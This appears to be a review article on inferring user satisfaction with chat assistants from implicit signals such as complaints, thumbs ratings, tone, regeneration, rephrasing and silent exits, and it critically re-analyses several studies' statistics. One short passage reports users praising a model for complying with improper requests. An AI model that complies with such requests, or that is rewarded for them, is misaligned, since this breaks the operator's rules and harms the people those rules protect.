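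How often the signal occurs depends heavily on what counts as a reaction. Hong and colleagues searched 40,000 sessions for fixed phrases and found 199 complaints and 187 dismissals, so at most 1% of sessions had either. Nam and colleagues used a language model, which labelled about 7% of messages as negative in tone and 1% as positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and counted every follow-up that implied the answer fell short, including rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. They counted 109 of the 111 messages that came fifth or later in a conversation as feedback.

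One of the paper's examples is a user who asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot. The user wanted more from the answer but may have been happy with it as a first draft. A strict definition of a complaint misses most unhappy users, but a broad one also counts routine requests like this.

### Thumbs ratings and follow-up messages in ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to label users' next messages as Good, Bad or Unknown, with instructions that OpenAI doesn't disclose. They compared the labels with outside raters' judgments and with the users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

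For the first test, three staff members labeled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The average kappa between two raters was only 0.20. Between GPT-5 and the raters' most common label, it was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.27). In the same kind of test on whether a message was about paid work, the two kappas were 0.66 and 0.83, so the procedure can produce good agreement when the question is easier.

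However, the raters saw only the user's next message and a one-sentence summary of the earlier ones. They didn't see the assistant's answer, because answers are long and it can take an expert to evaluate them. A rater who reads "shorter" without seeing the answer can't tell whether the assistant ignored a length limit. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier because they think the low kappas mainly reflect how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text, which is probably true but gives little reason to trust the labels.

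The second test is more informative because it uses the users' own judgments. The researchers sampled one in 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept roughly 60,000 answers that had both a thumbs rating and a next message. Thumbs-up made up 86% of the ratings. Good messages were 9.5 times as common as Bad ones after a thumbs-up, but only about as common as Bad ones after a thumbs-down.

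We can use these figures to calculate how often a Bad message follows a thumbs-down. If we ignore the Unknown label for now, 1,000 rated answers include 140 thumbs-down, followed by 70 Good and 70 Bad messages, and 860 thumbs-up, followed by Good and Bad messages in a ratio of 9.5 to 1.

| | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next message Bad | 70 | 82 | 152 |
| Next message Good | 70 | 778 | 848 |
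| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 152 Bad messages, 70 (46%) follow a thumbs-down, and the rest follow a thumbs-up. The classifier flags half of the disliked answers and has a kappa of 0.39 with the thumbs, so it performs almost the same as the invented signal used earlier to explain these measures. A Good message is even less informative, because about 92% of Good messages follow a thumbs-up, compared with 86% of all rated answers.

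Including the Unknown messages can only lower the 46%. Chatterji and colleagues report that these messages split about evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Because thumbs-down are much rarer, removing equal numbers from both groups removes a larger share of the thumbs-down. If 100 of the 1,000 messages are Unknown, 50 in each group, then 45 Bad messages follow a thumbs-down and 77 follow a thumbs-up, so the share of Bad messages that follow a thumbs-down falls to 37%.

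(The wording could also mean that Unknown was equally common after both ratings, in which case the share stays at 46%. On the first reading, half of all Unknown messages follow a thumbs-down, so a message that GPT-5 couldn't interpret would be a better sign of a disliked answer than one it called Bad. That is odd enough to make the second reading tempting.)

The 46% ceiling applies to people who rate an answer and then write another message, and these people were mostly happy. If 30% of all answers disappointed users, and users reacted as the raters did, 69% of Bad messages would follow a disappointing answer. Thumbs ratings don't reveal the true share of disappointing answers, for the reasons discussed in the previous section.

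OpenAI also uses the labels to track ChatGPT over time. Good messages were about three times as common as Bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The answers may have improved, but the mix of requests also changed. In July 2024, users asked for information or advice about as often as they asked ChatGPT to produce something. A year later, the shares were 52% and 35%. Requests for information or advice have a higher ratio of Good to Bad, so the overall ratio would have risen somewhat even if the answers had not improved.

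Comparisons between topics have a similar problem. The ratio was above 7 for self-expression (which includes chitchat and personal reflection), 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for images and other media. People usually request changes after asking for an image or a piece of code, but have little to correct when they chat about their day. The low ratios may therefore reflect both how people work on these tasks and how well ChatGPT does them.

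### Tone in developers' messages

Nam and colleagues used a program that was far less likely to label a message positive or negative. It labeled about 90% of the developers' follow-up messages neutral, which is partly why only 32 answers had both a thumbs rating and a follow-up with a clear tone.

In those 32 cases, tone and thumb rating were associated more strongly than chance would easily explain (chi-square 7.98, p < 0.01). The correlation between two yes/no variables is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of cases, here √(7.98/32), or about 0.5. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be anything from weak to strong.

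Only 32 of the roughly 200 answers the developers had rated, about one in six, got a next message with a clear tone. The rest got a neutral message or none. People who click a thumb presumably have stronger opinions than most, so tone would probably miss the great majority of dissatisfied users even if the program never misread a message.

In a larger test, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category and the surrounding conversation. The program's label matched theirs in 75% of cases overall: 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive. The developers who wrote the messages did not label them, so this test measures only how well the program's labels match other people's judgments of tone.

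The figure for neutral messages matters most. The sampling suggests it means that a quarter of the messages the program labeled neutral did have a tone. If so, the program missed more reactions than it found. It labeled about 75% of all turns neutral, so it would have missed reactions in about 19% of turns, compared with the 8% it flagged.

Nam and colleagues also checked whether tone predicts who keeps using the assistant. They averaged each developer's scores over four weeks and recorded whether the developer came back in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounts for about 2% of the variation in returning. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, likewise lists frustration among the strongest negative predictors of continued engagement.

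The developers who didn't come back had more negative average sentiment, but their averages also varied more. Part of that spread may be because people who are about to drop a tool probably use it less, and an average over three messages varies more than an average over fifty.

### Messages after answers that users had marked

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cover only the answers users chose to rate. Saito and colleagues assumed that users were not dissatisfied with the answers they left unmarked, so every message in their ChatGPT conversations had a label. Their best method reached an area under the precision-recall curve of about 33%, compared with 17.8% for chance.

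The researchers also varied what the programs were given as input. They trained BERT-small, a small language model, on part of the data and tested it on the rest. It scored 33.1% when given only the user's message, 32.0% when given only the assistant's answer, and 33.0% when given both. These differences are well within the variation between test runs, so the reaction in the user's message added practically nothing to what this model could infer from the answer.

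Both scores in this comparison may be too high. The researchers divided the data message by message, so messages from one conversation could end up in both the training and the test data. With only 107 conversations, a model might learn to recognize the subject of a chat with an unhappy user, and it could do that from an answer as easily as from a reaction.

GPT-5.1, which had no training on these chats, did benefit from the user's message. Without labeled examples, it scored 25.9% with the message alone and 20.3% with the answer alone. With both, its score fell to 19.9%, barely above chance. Saito and colleagues think changes of subject caused the drop. In one chat, the assistant had explained how to build a search function and the user replied with a single line of code. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged the message only when it was also given the answer, apparently because the message didn't follow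 from the answer.

Changes in how the user wrote were a better clue, at least in English. Local outlier factor, a method that looks for cases unlike their neighbors, scored 20.0% with the message alone and 32.8% with the user's previous message added. The dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect with this addition averaged 10 words, compared with 28 for those that were easy to detect without it, and differed more in style from the previous message.

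The previous message brought no consistent gain in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. These datasets contain only 20, 6 and 50 dissatisfied messages, respectively, so the results could easily be due to chance, though people may well complain differently in different languages.

### Polite, terse and pasted messages

Thanks are weaker evidence of satisfaction than they look. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* treats short messages such as "ok thank you!" as a social routine that often appears at the end of a successful exchange. But people also thank a shop assistant who couldn't find what they wanted, and a user who has given up on getting an answer may likewise type "ok thank you!"

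Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. They read some of these chats and saw users praising the model for going along with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Such praise is a valid signal of satisfaction, but a company that rewarded the model for it would be training the model to break the company's rules.

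Terse messages are hard to interpret because they may contain no evaluation. In one chat from Saito and colleagues' data, a user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then wrote "5 more". The user had marked the answer as dissatisfying, even though the request seems to come from someone enjoying the list. The researchers note that nearly identical messages in the dataset have opposite labels. A program that reads only the message can't classify both correctly.

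Pasted text is mostly a problem in programming chats. Nam and colleagues found that their program often labeled pasted error messages negative, presumably because they contain words like "failed". They added a step to exclude pasted text and scored only the developer's own words. This removes false alarms, but probably also some real complaints. If code the assistant just wrote fails, the pasted error message is evidence of a problem with the answer, even if the developer adds no comment.

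Users may also be unhappy about something other than the chat. *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) gives the example of a user who mentions that the cat has just thrown up on the couch. This user would sound unhappy whatever the chatbot had said. For this reason, See and Manning decided against using sentiment for their own chatbot and looked for explicit complaints instead.

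### Complaints and mistakes

Their chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, was Stanford's entry in a 2019–2020 Amazon competition that let Alexa customers chat with it for as long as they liked. It used GPT-2, a far weaker model than today's, for free conversation, so its error rates don't represent those of current chatbots. But the study compares users' complaints with a person's assessment of the chatbot's replies, which the studies of thumbs ratings and tone don't do.

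See and Manning distinguished eight kinds of dissatisfied user message, including requests for clarification, criticism, objections to personal questions and requests to stop. About 12% of user messages fit at least one of these categories. A member of the team then checked 100 randomly chosen chatbot replies for mistakes, such as repeating itself or ignoring what the user had said, without seeing how the user had responded. Of these replies, 53 contained at least one mistake, but users complained in their next message after only 8 of the 53 (15%).

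If the sample had the usual rate of complaints, about 12 in 100, then around four of them followed a reply without a mistake. Complaints would then have been about twice as common after a mistake (15%) as after a reply without one (8%). Two thirds of the complaints would have followed a mistake, but 53% of all replies contained one. These figures are rough because the counts are very small, but complaints appear to have low recall and only modest precision as a signal of mistakes.

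*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) found nearly the same share among older adults who used Alexa at home for a month. They reacted aloud to 87 of Alexa's 632 errors, or 14%. This is probably close to the true rate of spoken reactions, because a separate device recorded remarks that Alexa didn't pick up. Participants reacted more often when Alexa misheard a request and did the wrong thing than when it failed to respond or said it couldn't help.

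Users also tolerate some mistakes better than others. Repetition bothered Chirpy's users most and significantly predicted six of the eight kinds of complaint. Logical errors, such as a strange or unfounded assumption, were the only kind of mistake that didn't significantly predict any of them. According to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, some users used these errors as a chance to teach the bot, including one who explained that cleaning your room means picking things up and putting them away.

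Current assistants seldom repeat themselves or ignore the user outright, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes presumably consists of subtle ones that draw few complaints. Chirpy's users could recognize a silly remark about housework, but someone who asks about tax law because they don't know it is less likely to notice a mistake, and therefore less likely to complain.

Users also often complained when the chatbot Chirpy had made no mistake. Some were happy to tell it about their lives, while others asked whether it was spying on them when it asked what they were doing. Users who had complained earlier in the chat were more likely to be offensive, even after a good reply. Counting each complaint against the most recent answer will therefore sometimes blame the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also assume that complaints are about the most recent answer, and they list this as a limitation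 of their study.

See and Manning also trained a model to predict whether a reply would lead to a complaint. Its predictions correlated at 0.28 with actual complaints but at only 0.02 with mistakes in the reply, because the model had learned mainly that users who were already annoyed would stay annoyed.

Yet the model was of some use for choosing replies. It picked the one of 20 candidate replies that it predicted was least likely to draw a complaint, and an evaluator compared this pick with a random one from the same set, without knowing which was which. Across 270 conversations, the evaluator preferred the model's pick in 46% of cases and the random one in 36%. This is probably because all 20 candidates answered the same user at the same point, so the user's mood couldn't affect the ranking, and the ranking depended instead on the little the model had learned about the replies themselves.

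### Whether complaints help to improve answers

Complaints often describe what is wrong with an answer. If those faults are real, a language model given the complaints should be able to write better answers than one without them. Two research groups have tested this and disagree about the result.

Liu and colleagues took answers that had drawn negative feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a website where people compare models. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer twice, once from scratch and once using the old answer and the user's complaint. A reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, compared the two new versions. On the LMSYS chats, the version informed by the complaint won 48% of the comparisons when the reward model was also given the complaint and 19% when it wasn't.

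Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the new answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, models trained on the informed answers did better than models trained on the answers from scratch in three of four comparisons, and about equally well in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, the models trained on the informed answers did worse in all four comparisons, with the largest drop from 51.7 to 31.8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to supply what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. They conclude that feedback in chats is a noisy training signal.

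Some of this noise probably came from the program used to find the feedback. On the fully labeled conversations, it had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%. By the paper's counts, just over 60% of the messages in that set contain feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been about as precise. A training set collected this way contains many messages that aren't complaints, so the poor results may be due to the program's errors as much as to what users wrote.

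Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that complaints do help and that automated judges overlook the improvement. They had two models rewrite answers with and without the complaint, then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decide whether each rewrite resolved the complaint. They tested 1,000 real complaints and 2,000 answers in which they had planted an error, such as a missing condition in a database command.

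| Rewriting model | Type of complaint | Resolved without seeing it | Resolved after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | Real | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About a planted error | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | About a planted error | 49% | 81% |

(For the smaller model and planted errors, the text of the paper gives 43% and 78% instead.)

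The researchers then selected the real cases in which only the informed rewrite had resolved the complaint. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both rewrites, but not the complaint, and asked which was better. It chose the informed rewrite in 34% of cases for the larger rewriting model and 54% for the smaller one. The researchers found that rewrites made without the complaint tended to change the style, and they think the judge overrated these changes. If so, the reward model's 19% in the earlier study doesn't show that complaints are useless, because a judge that can't tell what was wrong would be expected to give a poor score even if complaints were useful.

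The reply's weak point is its measure of resolution. Gemini's decisions about resolution agreed well with a human check for planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less well for real complaints (kappa 0.24, 63 cases). All the resolution rates for real complaints depend on those decisions, and so does the finding that the judge chose wrongly. If a rewrite didn't resolve the complaint, the judge was not wrong to prefer the other one.

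The measure also favors the informed rewrites by design, because it measures whether a rewrite did what the user asked for in the complaint, and only the informed rewrites were made with access to the complaint. Users can also be mistaken, as some must be when they tell ChatGPT that its answer is wrong because a friend got a different one. Revising an answer to satisfy a mistaken complaint may make the answer worse.

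The planted errors avoid these problems, but the complaints about them were unusually helpful because a language model with information about the error wrote them and included the fix. Complaints with the full correction raised the resolution rate by 9 percentage points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. Complaints that only called the answer wrong raised it by 3 and 10 points. Real complaints vary between these extremes.

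The reply also doesn't explain one of the earlier results. Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred the informed version only 48% of the time even when its input included the complaint, so a missing complaint can't be the reason. The model may just have been bad at judging responses, since it was older and smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Before the experiment with real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another model to remove those that wouldn't matter to other people asking the same question. It kept only 48%, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. A typical removed complaint came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan, though the recipe may have been excellent. So roughly half of the complaints are evidence about the quality of the answer, while the others show only that the user wanted something different. Those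 others will count as false alarms if a study tests complaints against expert judgments, but may not if it tests them against the user's own rating.

Human judges might settle the dispute, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small comparison and found it too difficult, because the answers were long and the annotators sometimes lacked the expertise they needed. The users who complained would find it easier, since they know what they were missing, but both studies used old logs and couldn't ask them.

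## Regenerating and rephrasing

Users who want a different answer often ask again without commenting on the one they have. They can press the regenerate button, resend the request in the same or similar words, or refine it with a new condition. For example, a user who asked for a thank-you email to a client might add "mention the discount". Analysts tend to count all three as one signal. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes repeating or rewording a request as perhaps the simplest feedback users give, but satisfied users also regenerate answers and repeat or refine their requests.

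According to Cloudscape's *Response regeneration*, a page of guidelines for interface designers, the regenerate button gives the model exactly the same input again, while a typed "try again" is a new message that the model interprets in the context of the conversation. Regenerating an older answer also removes every message that came after it. An analyst who has only the final version of the conversation would then miss both the rejected answer and anything the user wrote about it.

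Some chat interfaces use the same button for regenerating a response and for refining it. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, a help page for the college's chat tool, describes a single icon that offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". A log that records only clicks on the icon would count all three as regenerations.

| Act | Reason other than a bad answer | What the log would show |
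|---|---|---|
| Regenerating | Wants variety, or drafts to compare | Several complete answers to one request, perhaps with a return to an earlier one |
| Regenerating | Technical failure | An error or a cut-off answer before the click |
| Regenerating | Changed mind | Nothing distinctive, unless the log includes menu choices such as "More Concise" |
| Repeating or rewording | Wants variety, or drafts to compare | The same request again, or a short message such as "another" |
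| Repeating or rewording | Technical failure | The same message twice, with an error or no answer in between |
| Repeating or rewording | Changed mind | A similar message with one detail changed |
| Refining | Wants variety, or drafts to compare | A request for a further version, such as "now a funnier one" |
| Refining | Technical failure | A request to finish a cut-off answer |
| Refining | Changed mind | A condition that conflicts with the earlier request |
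| Refining | Next step in ordinary work | A condition that the earlier request didn't mention |

Technical failures are the easiest to rule out, provided the system logs its errors. A wish for variety is the hardest, because a user who dislikes a draft and one who wants a second draft for comparison can leave identical logs. For refinements, it helps to check whether the condition is new. A user who has to repeat a request for three sentences probably got a bad answer, but one who first mentions length after reading a draft may have only just thought of it. Liu and colleagues likewise exclude ordinary follow-up questions from feedback in their labeling scheme.

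### Rephrasing on voice assistants

Engineers working on voice assistants had more reason to treat a rephrased request as a sign of failure than those working on chatbots do. People mostly ask voice assistants to do one thing, and someone who repeats nearly the same request a few seconds later probably didn't get what they asked for.

Park and colleagues used rephrased requests to work out what Alexa should have done. Alexa turns each request into an interpretation, such as "play a song" with Taylor Swift as the artist. Their software labeled a request a defect if the user seemed dissatisfied with the result. If the user then rephrased the request and seemed content, the researchers assumed that the interpretation of the new request was also correct for the original. They trained a model on such pairs, used it to correct other failed requests, and added the corrections to Alexa's training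 data.

They then compared the old and new versions on 2,000 requests. The new version interpreted 367 of them better and 196 worse, and nearly all the rest were ties. When one version was better, it was the new one 65% of the time. Most of the gain came from a few kinds of request. Among 200 factual questions, 77 improved and 25 got worse, while requests about shopping and smart-home devices hardly changed. Rephrasings evidently contained usable information about Alexa's mistakes, but the test doesn't show how often a single rephrasing followed a mistake. The researchers also filtered the defects heavily, keeping those that a model could predict with confidence.

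The assumption that a repeated request means the first response failed is less safe for chat assistants than for voice assistants. Someone who asks Alexa twice for a song almost certainly wants the same song both times, but someone who asks a chat assistant twice for an essay plan may have learned from the first plan what they want, or may want two plans. Typing also avoids speech-recognition errors, which are an obvious reason for people to repeat themselves to a voice assistant.

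### What dissatisfied ChatGPT users do next

In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) paid people to look through their last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations and pick out answers that had dissatisfied them. For each answer, participants rated their dissatisfaction, identified any later message in which they had tried to fix the problem, and rated the attempt's success from 1 to 10. After removing unreliable data, the researchers had 377 disliked answers from 249 conversations by 94 users.

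| What the user did next | Cases | Share of cases | Average effectiveness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the request more specific | 183 | 38.4% | 6.0 |
| Pointed out or questioned a mistake | 73 | 15.3% | 4.2 |
| Repeated or slightly reworded the request, or asked for "more" or "another" | 45 | 9.4% | 4.0 |
| Changed the task or split it up | 12 | 2.5% | 5.2 |
| Made no attempt to fix the problem | 164 | 34.4% | – |

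The shares are out of 477 cases, because users sometimes tried several things after one answer. In 164 of these cases, users tried nothing and either left or carried on without mentioning the problem. If each of the 164 belongs to a different answer, as seems likely, users did nothing about 44% of the answers they disliked. The average across users is similar, at 47%.

Users repeated or reworded their request after at most 45 of the 377 disliked answers (12%), so an analyst who relied on this signal would miss nearly nine in ten of them. Users added detail much more often, and this worked better. How often they eventually solved the problem is unclear. Kim and colleagues report that users tried something in 66% of cases and that 58% of these attempts succeeded, which implies a success rate of 38% across all cases, but they report 28%.

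Users tended to point out the mistake when information was inaccurate, but often did nothing after a refusal or an answer whose reasoning they couldn't follow. A count of rephrased requests would therefore miss many unwelcome refusals.

Participants who knew little about language models seemed to repeat themselves more. Repetition made up 14.5% of their cases, compared with 6.1% for those who knew more, and they found it less effective. But the gap shrinks to 11% versus 8% when each user is weighted equally, so a few people may account for much of it.

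The researchers included only answers from GPT-3.5, and people may well react differently to today's much better models. Participants also earned an extra £0.75 for each further disliked answer they reported in a conversation, which may have encouraged them to report trivial ones. The researchers coded only what users typed, so the figures don't cover use of the regenerate button.

A more basic limitation is that the sample contains only disliked answers, so it shows how often dissatisfied users repeat a request but not how often a repeated request means dissatisfaction. Suppose users dislike 14% of answers and repeat the request after 12% of those. If they also repeat it after 1% of the answers they like, 66% of repeated requests follow a disliked answer. If they repeat it after 5% of the answers they like, the share falls to 28%.

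Satisfied users may often repeat their requests. Hong and colleagues' 40,000 sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests. If users repeated requests only after answers they disliked, and did so after 12% of those answers, the sessions would have contained about 86,000 disliked answers, or more than two per session. That seems too many, although the sessions may have been long and the two groups of users may behave differently.

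### Follow-up queries to a search assistant

A study from the same Korean university, KAIST, covers answers of varying quality. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, used 2,061 exchanges from the logs of Cue:, a search assistant from the Korean company Naver. Each included a query, the assistant's answer and the user's next query. Eight trained outside raters scored satisfaction with the answer on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 classified the next query by its motive and its form. In a test on laboratory conversations, GPT-4's classifications matched the researchers' own about 73% of the time.

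Users were less satisfied when they followed up to express the same need in different words or to react to the answer. Three forms of follow-up were associated with low satisfaction: criticizing the answer, substituting a condition (asking for the same thing in another way), and removing a condition. Requests for additional information and queries that added a condition did not stand out for low satisfaction.

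One laboratory task was to find a dishwasher for about $500. A user who follows up with "only quiet ones" is adding a condition, which isn't a particular sign of dissatisfaction. Repeating the request with "affordable dishwashers" is a worse sign. Removing a condition also refines the query, but it was associated with low satisfaction. Raters often found the answer uninformative when the user then reworded the query, so users may drop a condition because the original search found too little.

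This result is compatible with the ChatGPT study, in which making the request more specific was the most common reaction to a disliked answer. Satisfied users also add conditions, so an added condition is weak evidence that the user disliked the answer, even though many disliked answers are followed by one.

The differences are statistically clear but small. Kim, Choi and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the satisfaction scores and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. Motives account for about 3% of the variation in ranks (H = 56.65) and forms for about 4% (H = 79.88). Each share is the test result, H, divided by the number of cases minus one.

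These shares are probably too low. GPT-4 misclassified about a quarter of the test queries, which blurs the differences between groups. The researchers also dropped 239 cases in which the assistant had failed completely or the raters couldn't tell what the user wanted, and complete failures presumably lead to a lot of rewording. However, the raters considered factual accuracy and safety, so their scores are partly judgments of quality, and the users' own opinions might show a different pattern.

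### The regenerate button

No public study appears to compare presses of the regenerate button with users' ratings of the same answers, so nobody outside the chatbot companies can say how often a regeneration signals dissatisfaction.

The closest evidence comes from Chai, an app in which people chat with fictional characters and friends for entertainment. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that every answer a user "retried" was unsatisfactory and that all other answers were reasonable. They trained a small language model to predict retries. The chatbot then wrote several candidate answers to each message and showed the user the one with the lowest predicted chance of a retry.

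After 30 days, the share of new users who were still active was 24.7% higher than for the same chatbot without this selection, give or take about 4.5 points. The gain was 12.1% when the model instead predicted whether the user would keep chatting, and 30.3% when it predicted both.

A model trained on retries picked answers that kept more people using the app, so retries probably contain some information about what users like. But the model learned from a very large number of answers, and it could have found a pattern even if most retries came from idle curiosity. Returning to an entertainment app is also not the same as being satisfied with an answer. The gain in retention doesn't seem to come from making retries rarer, because the retry rate fell by about the same amount (8% to 9%) under all three models.

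Irvine and colleagues could have tested retries directly against star ratings, but they report no such comparison. The dataset they released contains 50 million partial conversations and records both retries and any star ratings. The app asks for a rating on 5% of answers, so even a low response rate should yield many thousands of ratings. Anyone making the comparison will need to check whether a rating belongs to the original answer or its replacement. They will also have few bad ratings to work with, since 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars.

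ChatGPT used to ask users, after they regenerated an answer, whether the new one was better, worse or the same. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 331 (63%) had answered this question at least once. Only 7.6% of the 331 said they answered it every time, and about half did so "sometimes" or "rarely". These figures are probably too high for ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers looked for people who give feedback. People who used the thumbs buttons were also more likely to have answered the question, so few of the answers may have come from people who otherwise rate nothing.

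The survey didn't cover what people answered, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published it. The answers would allow a neat test. Since the button gives the model the same input again, the original and the new answer are two random draws from the same source. If people regenerated for reasons unrelated to the quality of the original, they should call the new answer better about as often as worse. If they regenerated mainly after poor answers, "better" should be more common, simply because the original was below the model's usual standard. (The test would miss requests that the model always handles badly, where a dissatisfied user would probably choose "same".)

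Errors and ambiguous wording could spoil this test. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a GPT-4 user complains of regularly having to regenerate because of server problems. The user then can't say whether the new response is better, having seen only an error message in place of the original. In another post, *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, a developer describes the same problem after network errors and points out that "better" could refer to speed as well as content.

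The way an answer appears on the screen can also affect how people vote. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually, as the model wrote it, and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Voters also called the instant version incorrect more often. ChatGPT normally displays both answers gradually, so this effect may be small there, but it shows that more than the text influences people's votes between two answers.

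What a click on the regenerate button means can depend on the button's design. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ZhurinovBeket complains that regenerating now permanently removes the previous answer. A reply confirms that "Try again" replaces the old answer, whereas the earlier design kept several versions. A user who liked an answer could previously ask for another without losing the first. Now that user would lose it unless they had copied it, so a click is probably a stronger sign of dissatisfaction than it used to be. If so, ChatGPT's regeneration rates before and after the change can't be compared directly.

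Researchers outside the companies could get some of the missing data from users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories, which they had requested under European data-protection law. The donated files include the conversations and, from those who agreed to share it, a list of the answers they had rated. If the files also include answers that users replaced, researchers could check how often people gave a thumbs-down to an answer they regenerated. But users rate so few answers that 300 histories may not contain enough cases.

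## Leaving: satisfied users and users who gave up

A chat log normally ends with an answer from the assistant. The user may have stopped there because they got a working spreadsheet formula, because they concluded that the assistant would never get the formula right, because their train arrived, or because they decided to try a different chatbot.

Many silent users are unhappy. In a study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, ChatGPT users did nothing about roughly 44% of the answers they disliked. Other silent users are just busy. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes a planning assistant that starts conversations with people about their day. The 12 participants left the last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations (32%), perhaps because they were distracted or because the assistant had changed the subject before they could reply. People who go to a chatbot with their own request have more reason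 to answer, but they get distracted too.

### From search pages to chat

Search companies met this problem first. They had long treated a search without a click as a failure, but then they began to show the weather, exchange rates and phone numbers on the results page. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for searches that the results page had answered.

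Researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from Google's logs in the United States, Japan and China. A search counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They judged from the wording of each search alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. Such a page could answer "1 USD in GBP", but not "free ringtones", because that user wants a file. On phones, answerable searches made up 55% of abandoned searches in the United States, 50% in China and 32% in Japan. On computers, the shares were 32%, 23% and 19%, respectively.

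These are upper limits, because "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for example, counts as answerable even though Google's page didn't give the fare. When the researchers looked at the real pages, they found a clear or possible answer for an average of 70% of the answerable searches on phones and 56% on computers. They couldn't tell whether any of the users were satisfied.

Pew Research Center (2025) found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of Google result pages with an AI-written summary and 16% of those without one. The data cover nearly 69,000 searches by 900 US adults (The Decoder, *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*). The summary may have answered the question, or people may have believed a wrong summary. Google may also show summaries mostly for the kinds of question that people ask last. Browsing data can't show which of these explains the difference.

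*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports on outside raters who watched video recordings of search sessions at Microsoft. The raters judged 53% of 1,895 abandoned searches successful, compared with 94% of 5,009 searches with a click. The sample overrepresents difficult sessions, so the shares in ordinary traffic will differ. Still, a missing click on a results page is some evidence that a search failed, because successful searches usually have one.

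In a chat, the answer appears in the window, so the user doesn't need to click anything. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues make the same point in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016) about Microsoft's Cortana, whose users talk to their phones instead of clicking. By Li and colleagues' definition, the last answer of almost every chat would count as abandoned. A search company can compare abandoned searches with those that led to a click, but a chat company has no such comparison group and can observe only when users left and whether they said anything first.

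### What silence adds to the base rate

Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with a conversation, and that 90% of the satisfied and 60% of the dissatisfied leave silently. The rest write a parting message, such as thanks or a complaint. For 1,000 conversations, this gives:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left silently | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| Wrote a parting message | 80 | 80 | 160 |
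| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 840 silent users, 720 (86%) were satisfied. The analyst would have estimated 80% without knowing how anyone left, so silence raises the estimate by six percentage points. If only half of all users were satisfied, there would be 450 satisfied and 300 dissatisfied silent users, and silence would raise the probability of satisfaction from 50% to 60%.

Bayes' rule puts this more compactly:

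odds of satisfaction after silence = odds before × (share of satisfied users who leave silently / share of dissatisfied users who leave silently).

Here the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1. A parting message is more informative, since half of the users who wrote one were dissatisfied, compared with 20% of all users.

The 90% and 60% are invented, but silence is weak evidence of satisfaction under most plausible values. It would raise the probability of satisfaction from 80% to 95% only if satisfied users were 4.75 times as likely as dissatisfied users to leave silently. If 90% of satisfied users left silently, no more than 19% of dissatisfied users could do so. Silence can also be evidence of dissatisfaction. In a product where satisfied users tend to say thanks, perhaps 60% of them leave silently and 90% of dissatisfied users do. Silence would then lower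 the probability of satisfaction from 80% to 73%.

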